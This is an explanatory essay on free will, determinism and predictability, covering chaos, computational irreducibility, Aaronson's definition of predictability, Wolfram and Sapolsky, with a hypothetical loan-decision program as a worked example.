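# Free will and predictability in complex decision-making systems

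## What are free will, determinism and predictability?

A system may be too complex for anyone to predict and still lack free will. Weather forecasts sometimes fail, for example, but people don't conclude that storms choose their paths. The claim is harder to judge for systems that make decisions, such as a brain, a company or software that sorts job applications, because they are hard to predict and also appear to make choices. Philosophers have argued about free will for more than two thousand years, and much of the argument has been about whether the past already determines what people do. This is a separate question from whether anyone could predict what people do, though the two are easily confused.

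Some writers connect free will with unpredictability. Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argued that even a deterministic decision process can have outcomes that nobody, including the decider, can know beforehand, and that this gives rise to the impression of having free will. His argument explains the impression but leaves open whether it is correct. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks that unpredictability is the wrong criterion for free will, in machines or in people.

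### Free will and moral responsibility

Most philosophers use the term "free will" to mean the capacity to choose among options with the kind of control that moral responsibility requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), some go further and define it as the strongest form of control that responsibility requires, whatever that turns out to be. This definition is meant to leave open whether free will exists and whether a thing made of neurons or circuits could have it.

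Moral responsibility comes in several kinds, and most of the debate about free will concerns accountability. A person is accountable for an action if she deserves blame for it when it is wrong, and praise when it goes beyond what anyone could reasonably expect of her. In the sense at issue, which the philosopher Derk Pereboom calls basic desert, she deserves the blame just because she did the act while understanding its moral status, whether or not blaming her does any good. One can also justify blame by its effects, as Thomas Hobbes did in the seventeenth century when he argued that it deters and reforms. The person blamed has to meet much weaker conditions for this kind of blame to be justified, and some disputes about free will are really about which kind the parties have in mind.

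Responsibility also requires more than control. A nurse who gives a patient a mislabelled drug has full control of what she does, but few people would blame her if she had no way of knowing the label was wrong.

One proposal is that this control consists in having alternative possibilities, the options open to an agent when it chooses. On a weaker reading of "open", a person could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she chosen to. On a stronger reading, a different choice must have been possible with everything up to that moment exactly the same. The weaker reading has trouble with a man whose agoraphobia prevents him from even choosing to go outside. It may still be true that he would go out if he chose to, so the weaker reading wrongly implies that he is able to. The stronger reading gets his case right, but it also implies that nobody has any alternatives if the past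 and the laws of nature fix every choice. Philosophers have proposed several readings in between, but none is generally accepted.

Another candidate for free will is sourcehood, which means that an agent is the source of her own action. If a gust of wind blows someone through a shop window, she is not the source of the damage. Philosophers disagree about actions whose causes work through the agent's own mind. Some hold that an agent is the source of an action if it comes from motives she identifies with, so an addict who hates his craving is not the source of what it makes him do. Others hold that an agent is not the source of an action if causes from before her birth were enough to bring it about.

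Reasons-responsiveness is the ability to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. Many philosophers offer it as an account of sourcehood, so the two candidates overlap. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who worked out the most detailed version, apply the test to the process that leads to the action. The process must be able to take in reasons, including moral ones. There must also be at least one possible situation, under the same laws of nature, in which there is a sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same process produces the other action because of that reason. Ordinary deliberation passes this test, but agoraphobia of the kind just described fails it, since no reason, however good, would get the man to go outside.

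Courts use similar ideas. Judges attribute a premeditated crime to the offender's free will, as List points out, but not harm caused by a sleepwalker. They do not ask whether the offender could have broken the laws of nature or whether she controlled everything that formed her character.

### Determinism, chance and prediction

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* shows why the definition refers to the whole world. Ted goes to the fridge for a beer when a football game starts. The nearby causes (the game is on, he is a bit thirsty, he has enjoyed other Saturdays like this) look like his reasons for going, but they don't guarantee that he goes, because a phone call with tragic news could stop him. Only the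 complete state of the world guarantees it, and if determinism is true, the complete state of the world in 1900 guarantees it too. This troubles people because Ted had no control over anything in 1900.

Determinism is different from fatalism, the idea that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. In a deterministic world, Ted's thirst still affects what he does. If he had not been thirsty, he might well have stayed on the sofa.

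Chance, in the sense that conflicts with determinism, means that the past and the laws of nature leave more than one outcome open and settle only the probability of each. Much of what people call chance is only ignorance. Identical coin tosses, for example, give identical results if experimenters control the starting conditions precisely and keep out interference. The decay of a radium atom may involve real chance, because on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, even the fullest possible description of the atom does not settle when it will decay. But in 1952 David Bohm worked out a deterministic version of non-relativistic quantum mechanics that yields the same predictions as the standard one, although nobody has yet extended it satisfactorily to all of particle physics. We do not know whether the actual world is deterministic.

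A prediction is a statement about what will happen. Determinism and chance concern only the world, while prediction also involves a predictor with a certain amount of information and computing power. An event is predictable in practice if someone could forecast it with the information, methods and computing power they actually have. It is predictable in principle if some possible predictor with enough information and computing power could forecast it, whether or not anyone can build one.

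The best-known picture of determinism also involves predictability. In *Essay on probabilities*, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and can do any calculation with this information. Nothing, past or future, would be uncertain to it. Laplace applied determinism to human choice too. He wrote that even "the freest will" cannot act without a motive that determines it, and that people think otherwise because they lose sight of their less obvious reasons.

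Laplace's intelligence is an excellent illustration of determinism but a poor definition of it. The intelligence has no limits, and it seems to view the world from outside. Later mathematical work showed that no intelligence inside a world like ours could have enough computing power to predict that world's future in full. Chaos, the rapid growth of tiny differences in a system's starting state, can defeat more modest forecasts as well. These limits on prediction don't stop the past from determining the future. A world with chance in it can also contain highly predictable things. Nobody can say when a particular radium atom will decay, but physicists can say very accurately what share of a large lump will have decayed after a given time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that, for human beings and other finite predictors, predictability and determinism are "simply not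 logically connected at all".

The same entry traces the worry about freedom to determinism rather than to prediction. Someone who could foretell a person's whole life might see that person as a puppet, but the life would be just as determined without an observer. If determinism threatens free will, then, it does so whether or not anyone can make the forecast.

### Compatibilists, libertarians and sceptics

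Philosophers disagree about whether free will could exist in a deterministic world. Those who think it could not, called incompatibilists, also disagree about whether people have free will. PhilPapers' *Free will* reports how 1,758 philosophers answered a question on the subject in the 2020 PhilPapers survey.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. About 59% of respondents accepted it or leaned towards it. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus held an early version, in which an action is up to you when it results from your own choice among the options you see and not from compulsion by outside circumstances. Hobbes and David Hume also took the opposite of freedom to be constraint, and they did not think a choice was constrained merely because it had causes. Their successors accept that constraints can be internal, as phobias and addictions are, and most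 now base their accounts of free will on the agent's responsiveness to reasons or her identification with her motives. Compatibilists need not believe that determinism is true or that everyone is free, only that determinism would not by itself rule out free will.

Libertarianism about free will, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, is the incompatibilist view that people have free will and that some choices are therefore undetermined. About 19% of respondents favoured it. The best-known argument for incompatibilism is the Consequence Argument, which Peter van Inwagen stated in its standard form. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us, so their consequences, including what we do now, are not up to us either. Because libertarians believe we do have free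 will, they must also explain how an agent can control a choice that nothing determines. Some say the agent's reasons cause the choice without making it inevitable. Others say the agent herself causes it, in a way that does not reduce to events in her mind. Nearly all libertarians also require reasons-responsiveness, so they would not count an undetermined twitch as free.

Free-will scepticism is the view that nobody has the free will needed to deserve praise or blame. About 11% of respondents chose "no free will". Some sceptics argue from determinism, but Galen Strawson's argument does not depend on it. He argues that people act as they do because of how they are mentally. To be ultimately responsible for an action, a person would have to be responsible for being that way, so she must have chosen to be that way, for reasons. She would then have to be responsible for being moved by those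 reasons, which requires an earlier choice, and so on without end. Strawson (2011), in *Free will*, grants that the experience of choosing convinces many people that they are absolutely responsible, and that no argument changes this. Alfred Mele objects that freedom belongs first to actions and only derivatively to character, so sceptics and their critics should be explaining how a person controls the choice in front of her. That seems right about ordinary control, but it is less clear that it answers a sceptic who wants to know why someone deserves to suffer for acting on a character she did not choose.

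Most of the remaining respondents combined views, proposed another one, found the question unclear or were undecided. In the departments that can be compared over time, support for compatibilism rose from 59% in 2009 to 63% in 2020. None of the survey's options mentioned prediction.

### A program that decides loan applications

Suppose a bank decides loan applications with a program made up of several million fixed rules, which engineers have added over decades. The same application always produces the same answer. Nobody can follow the rules from beginning to end, and when staff try to guess the program's answer to a difficult application, they are wrong about half the time.

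Determinism is strictly a thesis about the whole world, but a single machine can be deterministic in a similar sense. This machine is, as long as its hardware works, because the application and the rules together allow only one answer.

In practice, the bank's staff cannot predict what the program will do. It is still predictable in principle, because someone with a second copy could run the application through that copy first. If the bank handed out copies, the program would become predictable in practice, even though the program itself had not changed.

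Neither of the previous answers settles whether the program is free. Suppose an applicant missed several payments while he was in hospital and explains this in a letter. The program has no rule for letters, so it rejects him regardless of what the letter says. A compatibilist who cares about reasons-responsiveness will count that against the program, and equally against a program with ten rules that any clerk could memorise. A libertarian will say the program is not free because its answers are determined. A sceptic will also deny that it is free, and will say the same of the loan officer it replaced. None of these verdicts depends on the number of rules.

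Suppose the engineers add a device that settles borderline applications by radioactive decay. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, those decisions would no longer be determined, and a second copy of the program would not help anyone predict them. The man with the letter would be no better off, because his reasons would still not affect the decision. The old loan officer, by contrast, may have been so consistent that her colleagues could predict almost every decision she made. That would not by itself show that she lacked free will, because they were partly predicting how she would weigh the letters.

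## What separates predictability in principle from predictability in practice?

The bank's loan program is predictable in principle because someone could run a second copy of it. Nobody can copy a brain this way, and we don't know whether the laws of physics would allow it. Whether a brain is predictable in principle depends on what kind of predictor we are allowed to imagine, and people who use the phrase often don't specify one.

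### Five grades of predictability

Take a man who will decide next month whether to accept a job in another city. Someone who calls his decision predictable could mean any of five things:

1. The present state of the world and the laws of nature already fix what he will decide.
2. An external predictor could compute his decision. This is an imagined predictor outside the world, which knows the world's full state and does not affect it.
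3. A machine that the laws of physics allow could forecast his decision exactly, without destroying him in the process.
4. Such a machine could give only probabilities for his decision, but they would be well calibrated. (Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, the events they rate as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.)
5. Someone can forecast his decision now, with existing methods.

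The first of these is determinism applied to a single event, and it involves no predictor. The others involve increasingly realistic predictors, but an event can meet a later grade without meeting all the earlier ones. Radioactive decay, on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, fails to meet the first three grades, but physicists can already give accurate probabilities for it.

Different worries about freedom concern different grades of predictability. Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument requires that the past and the laws of nature fix a man's decision, whether or not anyone can predict it in practice. If he fears that his employer will guess his decision and stop negotiating, only what the employer can forecast with existing methods matters.

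Forecasts with existing methods also depend on who makes them. The man's wife has noticed that he keeps looking at houses near the new office, so she can predict his decision while his employer can't. But whether the past fixes his decision doesn't depend on who is predicting it.

### Two meanings of "in principle"

"Predictable in principle" can mean that an external predictor could compute the outcome, or that a physically possible machine could forecast it. Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, use it in the first sense, as Laplace would have. They hold that determinism implies predictability in principle, since the exact starting state would be enough to compute everything that follows. The philosopher Peter Saltzstein (2016), in *Chaos & An Unpredictable Tomorrow*, writes that complex systems can follow laws and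 still be "in principle unpredictable", because no instrument can measure their starting state with perfect accuracy. The two claims are compatible, because Allori and Bricmont have in mind an intelligence that knows the state without measuring it, while Saltzstein is thinking of people with instruments. Other writers use "predictability" only for what can be done in practice. The lecture notes *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026), for instance, define it as the practical ability to forecast from information of finite precision.

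The difference matters most in Bohm's deterministic version of quantum mechanics, which Allori and Bricmont defend. In this theory, every particle always has a definite position, and two deterministic laws govern how everything moves. But measuring instruments also consist of particles, whose positions have the same statistical spread as those of the particles under study, so no instrument can locate a particle more precisely than the standard quantum probabilities allow. An external predictor would not need an instrument, so it could know the positions and compute the result of any experiment. If the theory is true, the decay of an atom is predictable in principle, in Laplace's sense, but no machine anyone could build would predict it better than those probabilities do.

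In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) calls a system predictable if some technology consistent with the laws of physics would let an outside observer learn enough about it, without destroying it, to calculate well-calibrated probabilities for its future behaviour to any desired accuracy. The observer is outside the system but still part of the physical world. It does not matter whether anyone will build the technology in the next thousand years. Aaronson compares this to the way physicists ask whether the laws of physics allow information to get from one place to another, regardless of whether there is a phone line.

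The definition concerns the best forecast anyone could ever make, so it does not depend on the observer, as the wife's and the employer's forecasts do. But it needs rules for what the predictor may do and know. A predictor could shoot a woman and then correctly forecast that she will lie still. Aaronson excludes this, and he is also willing to exclude replacing her neurons one by one with microchips, since that would show only that she is predictable after the operation. Yet an interview or a brain scan also changes her a little, so he cannot exclude every change and has to stipulate which are allowed. The predictor should also receive a record of what she sees and hears, because nobody could forecast her half of a conversation without the other half. It must not start with a ready-made copy of her. If it answers "50/50" to every question, it has to show that nothing it could have measured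 would have improved the forecast.

Ordinary digital computers are predictable by Aaronson's definition, since a technician can read the memory and monitor the inputs without harming the machine. The bank's program remains predictable even after the engineers install the radioactive device as a source of quantum randomness, because the definition requires only accurate probabilities. Aaronson thinks nobody yet knows whether brains are predictable in the same sense.

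Aaronson also complains that determinism means very little if no possible prediction goes with it. A religious person might say that God has an encyclopedia of all future events that only God can read. A secular determinist can similarly insist that the present state of the world fixes the future. If the result of a measurement does not follow from the state as physicists describe it, she can add hidden variables to the state until it does. Experiments could refute her claim if she added further requirements, such as a ban on instantaneous influences between distant places, and experiments on entangled particles count heavily against hidden-variable theories with that ban. Without such requirements, no observation could refute her claim, and Aaronson concludes that it cannot threaten any free will worth talking about.

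Aaronson seems right that the bare claim of determinism is untestable, but it could still threaten free will, because the Consequence Argument doesn't require that anyone be able to find out that determinism is true. His complaint has more force against someone who asserts determinism without specifying the laws than against a theory such as Bohm's, which specifies them.

### How chaos limits a forecast

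A simple rule shows how an outcome can be fixed and still be very hard to forecast. The rule repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1−x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943, then about 0.0225. The rule involves no chance, so anyone who starts from exactly the same number will get the same sequence.

Now suppose a forecaster knows the starting number only approximately. One step of the rule multiplies a small error by roughly the size of 4(1−2x), which ranges from 0 to 4, so the error sometimes shrinks, but in the long run it grows. The standard measure of this growth is the Lyapunov exponent. In the lecture handout *Lyapunov Exponent*, Knill (2005) proves that the error doubles per step on average for all but a few exceptional starting points. He rewrites the rule in terms of a different variable, which turns its curved graph into a tent with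 two straight sides. The sides have slopes of 2 and −2, so each step exactly doubles a small difference.

This is enough to work out how far ahead a forecast can reach. If the initial error is e, then after n steps it is about e × 2ⁿ. The forecast stops being useful when this reaches the largest error the forecaster will tolerate, E. Setting e × 2ⁿ = E and solving for n gives the forecast horizon:

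n = log₂(E / e)

Suppose the error doubles at each step and the forecaster can tolerate an error of 0.1. If the initial error is 10⁻¹⁵, the forecast fails after about 47 steps. If she uses an instrument a million billion times more precise, with an error of 10⁻³⁰, it fails after about 96. Each halving of the initial error gains her one step, and each additional decimal digit gains a little over three. To see 1,000 steps ahead, she would need to know the starting number to about 300 decimal places.

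An even simpler rule, described in *The Transcendental Character of Determinism* (Suppes, 1993), makes the reason clearer. The rule doubles a number and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and discards the first. A forecaster who has measured 50 binary digits loses one at each step. After 50 steps, what happens next depends entirely on digits she never measured.

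Some deterministic systems can be forecast with less precision than this. Kim (2026), in *Initial-State Precision as a Predictive Resource*, calculated how many binary digits of the starting state a forecast needs as its horizon gets longer. The doubling rule requires one more digit per step. Kim then simulated a variant of the 4x(1−x) rule that is pushed up and down in a rhythm that never quite repeats. In its most regular setting, the precision needed soon stopped growing. In an intermediate setting, doubling the horizon required only a few more digits, however long the horizon already was. In the chaotic setting, each step again required a roughly fixed amount of additional precision. Near the edge of the intermediate range, an initial error of 10⁻⁸ had not grown to 0.05 after a million steps in several simulations. A system can therefore be sensitive to its starting state, in the mathematical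 sense, and still be easy to forecast for a very long time.

Predicting a chaotic system further ahead takes more precise arithmetic as well as better instruments. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) gives a general version of the horizon formula, in which the horizon also depends on the accuracy of the computer's arithmetic. Even if the forecaster knew the starting number perfectly, a computer that rounds to 16 digits would introduce errors. In Knill's example, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to the size of the whole range in about 53 steps.

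The formula also shows a gap in Saltzstein's argument. He is right that no measurement is perfectly accurate, so no single measurement can support forecasts of a chaotic system for all time. But forecasting to any particular horizon requires only finite accuracy. To show that no physically possible machine could forecast the system 1,000 steps ahead, one would need a reason why no instrument could measure to 300 decimal places, and chaos alone does not provide one.

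### Four obstacles to prediction

A forecast can fail because the forecaster lacks information or computing power, because measuring the system disturbs it, or because the laws of nature involve chance. These obstacles rule out different grades of predictability.

Missing information is the most common obstacle to prediction, and it usually rules out prediction only by existing methods. An external predictor has all the information by definition, and a physically possible machine could collect it too, unless physics prevents it. According to Aaronson, no known principle of classical physics would stop a predictor from measuring the starting state as precisely as it likes without disturbing the system. In a purely classical world, chaos would therefore make forecasts take more resources but would not make any particular forecast impossible.

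Some writers suspect that the digits missing from our measurements do not exist. *Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism* (2026) describes an approach in which a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, so the state of a system is never perfectly precise. Chaos then magnifies this imprecision until more than one visible outcome is possible. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) makes a similar case from simulations of three black holes, whose motion depended on differences smaller than the Planck length, which the paper takes to be the smallest possible division of space. If these arguments are correct, the outcome is not fixed, and even an external predictor could not compute it. But they assume that physical states have limited precision, whereas determinists normally assume that the state of the world is perfectly precise, and no experiment has yet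 shown that space has a smallest unit. Chaos cannot settle the question, because it would also magnify small errors in our knowledge of a perfectly precise state.

Measurement that disturbs the system is a more serious obstacle for physically possible machines. A thermometer slightly changes the temperature of whatever it touches, as Allori and Bricmont point out, but everyday disturbances like this are usually too small to matter. Niels Bohr thought living things might be different. In a 1932 lecture, he said we would doubtless kill an animal if we tried to find out what each of its atoms contributed to its vital functions. Quantum mechanics also sets a general limit, the No-Cloning Theorem, under which no physical procedure can take a system in an unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. A measurement extracts a little information about the state and destroys the rest.

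This prevents a physical machine from making exact forecasts wherever the outcome depends on such states, but it does not affect an external predictor, which doesn't need to measure anything. The machine may still be able to give good probabilities if it can trace the states to their source, such as a laser in the next room, and study that instead. Aaronson leaves open whether some of the brain's behaviour depends on states with no traceable source. If it does, no reliable probabilities would be available for that behaviour, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty.

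Even with all the information she needs, a forecaster may lack the computing power to predict an outcome with existing methods. Suppes gives the example of three bodies moving under one another's gravity. No general formula gives their later positions, so astronomers have to approximate the motion numerically. Some processes may even be computationally irreducible, which means that no method of finding the outcome is much shorter than running the process step by step. Whether this also prevents a physically possible machine from predicting the outcome depends on whether the forecast has to arrive before the event. Aaronson's formal definition sets no time limit, which he admits is a weakness. The definition does not clearly exclude a machine that would have to watch someone for 10¹⁰⁰ years before it could forecast what she does.

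Even an external predictor with unlimited computing power cannot predict every outcome if it works by following a procedure. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. The predictor can find out what a program will be doing after any given number of steps by running it that far, but it cannot always tell whether the program will ever stop. The program's rules and input still completely determine whether it does. So an outcome can be fixed without being predictable, even from outside the world, unless the predictor can do things that no computer can.

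Chance in the laws of physics makes exact forecasts impossible even for Laplace's intelligence, but it does not prevent forecasts of probabilities. Aaronson thinks the weather may be predictable in this weaker sense. He imagines measuring every molecule in the atmosphere as precisely as quantum mechanics allows, and having a supercomputer calculate a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain date next year. One extra butterfly could determine whether there is a storm, but it would probably not change the 23% by much, because that figure already averages over a huge number of ways the weather could develop. If so, the weather is predictable by Aaronson's definition, although no machine could predict whether the storm will come.

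### Prediction as evidence about determinism

Failed forecasts are poor evidence against determinism because forecasts can fail for so many reasons. The mathematician James Lighthill overlooked this in a lecture to the Royal Society for the 300th anniversary of Newton's *Principia*. He cited the discovery of chaos as proof that earlier scientists had made false claims about the determinism of systems that obey Newton's laws. Allori and Bricmont use the lecture as an example of confusing determinism with predictability, because chaos refutes only what those scientists believed about predictability.

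Suppes has a more striking example of a deterministic system that looks random. Two equal masses orbit each other, and a third body, too light to affect them, moves up and down along a line through the centre of their orbit. Newton's laws completely determine its motion. Suppose an observer records the time between successive crossings of the orbital plane, rounded down to a whole number of units. Mathematicians have proved that any sequence of large enough whole numbers can appear in this record if the third body starts in the right way. One could toss a coin forever, writing one such number for heads and a larger one for tails, and some starting state would reproduce the whole list. For a body that started this way, the record of past crossings would not help predict the next one.

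Successful forecasts are poor evidence for determinism, because chance events can also be predictable in aggregate. If a fair coin's tosses are truly random, nobody can predict the exact sequence of a thousand tosses, since all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences are equally likely. Yet a forecast of between 450 and 550 heads will be right more than 99% of the time. Suppes argues that probabilistic theories regularly produce laws as firm as those of deterministic theories. An insurer who forecasts the number of road accidents next year almost perfectly has therefore learned very little about whether any driver's choices were determined.

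Suppes goes further and claims that observation may never settle whether a process is deterministic. He relies on a theorem by the mathematician Donald Ornstein, which shows that some processes fit a deterministic model and one that includes chance equally well, however many observations anyone makes. One example is a billiard ball moving without friction on a table with a rounded obstacle in the middle, where each bounce off the obstacle magnifies small differences in the ball's path. Suppes concludes that determinists and their opponents can both keep their views without fear of refutation, and he suspects that most physical processes above a certain level of complexity also fit both kinds of model.

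The philosopher John Winnie is among the critics of this conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism also urges caution. If someone notes every 30 seconds which quarter of a billiard table the ball is in, the record will look random, but if she divides the table into two-centimetre squares and looks ten times a second, she will see the ball rolling in straight lines. This is a good reply where closer observation is possible. It helps less with a brain, because nobody can yet observe every relevant detail at once, and an irregular series of choices could come from chance or from deterministic processes too fine to see.

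## Does being too complex to predict give a system free will?

Nobody can yet forecast most of what people choose, and their choices often look irregular. Some writers think this unpredictability explains free will, or even provides it, without any chance in the laws of nature. The main argument against them has four steps:

1. Some systems are unpredictable in practice.
2. That is a fact about observers. It can change while the causes of a system's acts stay the same.
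3. Whether an act is free depends on the agent and on what caused the act.
4. So unpredictability in practice cannot, by itself, make an act free.

Most people in the debate accept step 3. Compatibilists, libertarians and sceptics disagree about which causes would make an act unfree, but they all look for the answer in the agent and in what led to the act. Nobody deserves blame just for surprising onlookers, so using "free" to mean "surprising to onlookers" would not capture the kind of freedom that matters for blame.

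### Pendulums and random numbers

Being unpredictable does not give a system free will. Storms are unpredictable, for example, and have no free will. A double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from the end of another, is a clearer example because the same system can be predictable or unpredictable. After a small push, it swings regularly and is easy to forecast. If someone releases it from high up, it moves chaotically, and two releases that look identical soon lead to different motions. If unpredictability gave a system free will, the pendulum would gain free will whenever someone released it from high enough.

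Computers produce unpredictable numbers by following fixed rules. One method, devised by Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub, repeatedly squares a number, divides by a fixed divisor and keeps the remainder. With a divisor of 253 and a starting number of 3, the remainders are 9, 81, 236, 36, 31 and 202. Writing 1 for each odd remainder and 0 for each even one gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. In practice, the divisor is enormous and is the product of two secret prime numbers. As far as anyone knows, a person who sees only the ones and zeros can then do no better than guess the next one. But a person who learns the divisor and the starting number, called the seed, can predict every digit, even though the program hasn't changed.

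A defender of unpredictability could object that pendulums and number generators have no goals, and that unpredictability may confer freedom only on systems that already act for reasons. But the man with the job offer in another city acts for reasons, and his wife can predict his decision while his employer can't. If unpredictability were what made such a system free, he would be free relative to his employer and unfree relative to his wife. He would also lose some of his freedom if she mentioned to the employer that he had been looking at houses, even if he never found out and his deliberation didn't change.

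### Wolfram on irreducible computation

The number generator is unpredictable only to people who don't know the seed. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram is interested in systems that remain hard to predict even for someone who knows all the rules and the exact starting state. His main examples are cellular automata, which are rows or grids of boxes that change step by step according to a fixed rule.

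In one of the simplest, each box is either filled or empty. A box in the next row is filled if exactly one of the three boxes above it (the one directly above and its two neighbours) is filled. Otherwise it is empty. Wolfram numbers this Rule 22. Starting from a single filled box, it gives:

```
start    · · · · ■ · · · ·
step 1   · · · ■ ■ ■ · · ·
step 2   · · ■ · · · ■ · ·
step 3   · ■ ■ ■ · ■ ■ ■ ·
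step 4   ■ · · · · · · · ■
```

This pattern has a shortcut. After 2, 4, 8 or any higher power of two steps, only the two outermost boxes are filled, so you can predict the row after 1,024 steps (two filled boxes, each 1,024 places from the start) without computing the rows in between. From an irregular starting row, the same rule produces a jumble of triangles of different sizes, and no comparable shortcut is known. If none exists, the process is computationally irreducible, and finding the thousandth row in effect requires computing the first 999.

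Wolfram (2002), in *A New Kind of Science*, suspects that although the brain's components presumably follow definite laws, no shortcut can predict its overall behaviour. He calls this the origin of the "apparent freedom of human will". He says a person watching one of his automata might well remark that it just decides to do this or that, although each of its cells plainly has no freedom. In his view, we credit a system with freedom mainly because we can't readily predict it. His explanation needs no outside randomness from chaos or quantum mechanics, because the rules themselves produce the complexity.

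Irreducibility causes some trouble for step 2 of the argument. The lack of a shortcut is a fact about the process that remains even when an observer learns more, so we can't attribute it to ignorance, as we can the number generator's unpredictability.

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and cognitive scientist, has a reply that does not depend on step 2. In a chapter of *Irreducibility and Computational Equivalence*, edited by Hector Zenil (2013), he imagines that Bob is a deterministic computing machine. Bob thinks for four steps, takes in one symbol from the outside world, thinks for another four, and so on. Alice knows all his rules but has no formula that tells her what state he will be in at some distant time. Bringsjord agrees with Wolfram that Alice will believe Bob is free, and he thinks her belief is rational. (He says that no computable function gives Bob's future states, which is too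 strong, since Alice could run the rules forward herself if she knew what Bob was going to perceive. Wolfram needs only the claim that she has no much quicker way.)

But Alice's belief could be rational and still false. Someone who doesn't know a puppet show's choreography can't predict how a puppet will be standing when the next act begins, yet the puppet has no free will. Bringsjord also argues that nothing seems to be up to Bob, because each of his states follows necessarily from his rules, his previous state and what he perceives. This argument assumes that an act can't be up to an agent if earlier states necessitate it. Bringsjord, a libertarian, accepts that assumption, but a compatibilist will reject it. The puppet example doesn't require the assumption, and it is enough to show that apparent freedom is not the same as freedom.

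Wolfram writes that people who follow definite rules "can still in a meaningful way show free will", so Bringsjord is not quite right that Wolfram never even hints that our decisions are in fact free. If Wolfram means this literally, his own principles make it hard to defend. He holds that human beings are computationally no more sophisticated than many simple programs and natural systems, which would give us as much reason to attribute free will to a storm as to a person. In a note on the law, he suggests that we hold young children less responsible because their computations are less sophisticated, and so less free of their surroundings and underlying rules. But young children are not noticeably easier to predict than adults. The more natural explanation is that they don't yet understand why actions such as hitting people are wrong.

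Some researchers accept Bringsjord's point and have looked for a computational property that comes closer to actual freedom. Krumm and Mueller (2021), in *Free agency and determinism*, propose computational sourcehood, which an agent has, roughly, if nobody can reproduce its behaviour without representing its internal workings. A predictor would then need something like a copy of the agent, so the agent would be the source of its acts in a way that a lookup table of its past behaviour is not. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) objects that even this is insufficient if a complete earlier mechanism fixes the act. That objection will persuade only incompatibilists. A compatibilist would worry instead that many systems without goals might also have computational sourcehood. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, adds conditions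 that would exclude such systems, for instance that the agent can recognise which circumstances matter to its goals and adapt to them. These added conditions seem to account for most of the distinction between agents and systems such as storms.

### Sapolsky on chaos, emergence and luck

The Stanford neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky thinks nobody has free will, and that chaos and complexity don't change this. His book *Determined* (2023) illustrates the argument with Rule 22, which determines each row of filled and empty boxes from the row before. In one exercise, a pattern that starts with a row of 25 boxes dies out by the third row, but filling one extra box, number 20, changes the outcome. Different starting rows can also lead to the same later row. For example, a fully filled row and an empty one both produce an empty row. An observer may therefore be unable to tell what a pattern came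 from or what it will become, even though each row follows from the one before. Similarly, our failure to trace the causes of a choice is not evidence that it had none.

Sapolsky makes a similar argument about emergence, the appearance of complex behaviour in a large collection of simple parts. For example, a slime mould in a maze first fills every path, then withdraws from the unnecessary ones until it has found the best route, although no part of it has a plan. Sapolsky accepts that emergent behaviour is often unpredictable, but denies that it frees the parts from the rules they follow. He writes that emergent systems "can't make the bricks that built them stop being brick-ish" (quoted in *More Determined Than Scientific?*, a 2025 critique of his book).

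This is the four-step argument applied to brains, and it is sound within its limits, but Sapolsky doesn't always stick to it. In a reply to critics, *In defense of our lives as biological machines* (2025), he writes that chaos makes Laplace's kind of prediction impossible and that any given moment "thus" contains multiple possible futures. That doesn't follow, because a row of boxes under Rule 22 has exactly one future, however hard it is to work out. Chaos shows at most that several futures are possible as far as we know.

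Sapolsky's case against free will rests mainly on a separate argument about luck. In an extract from the book, *You did it of your own free will?* (2024), he traces a person's act back through its causes. Neurons fired in the second before it, set off by something she saw or remembered. Hormones in the preceding hours affected how sensitive her brain was. Experience over months and years had changed the connections between her neurons, in a brain already shaped by her genes and her time in the womb, childhood and adolescence. Even the way her mother treated her in the first minutes of life reflected a culture that took centuries to form. She chose none of this, and Sapolsky concludes that we are nothing more than the biological and environmental luck that has brought us to the present moment.

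Sapolsky illustrates this with a graduation ceremony at which a member of the grounds crew is emptying the bins. He says that if this man and a graduate had each had the other's genes, time in the womb and childhood, they would be in each other's places.

He accepts that people can do what they want. A customer who wants chocolate ice cream can order it, and usually nobody is forcing her. But she did not choose to become someone who would want chocolate at that moment. Perhaps a miserable day had raised her stress hormones and made her less willing to risk a new flavour. The argument is close to Galen Strawson's regress, with biology supplying the earlier stages. It would be just as strong if scientists could predict her order, and not much weaker if a little chance had entered her history, because she wouldn't have chosen that either.

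### Does Sapolsky ask too much of free will?

Sapolsky challenges his opponents to find a neuron whose activity is independent of the brain's biological past. In a University of Chicago podcast, he similarly defined free will as the brain producing behaviour free of every earlier influence. The philosopher Mark Balaguer, in *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom*, agrees that nobody has this kind of free will. He also thinks nobody should want it, since it would mean making decisions without being influenced by one's preferences or anything one had learned. It also can't be what people mean by free will, because someone can say without contradiction that her mother's advice influenced her decision but that she made it freely.

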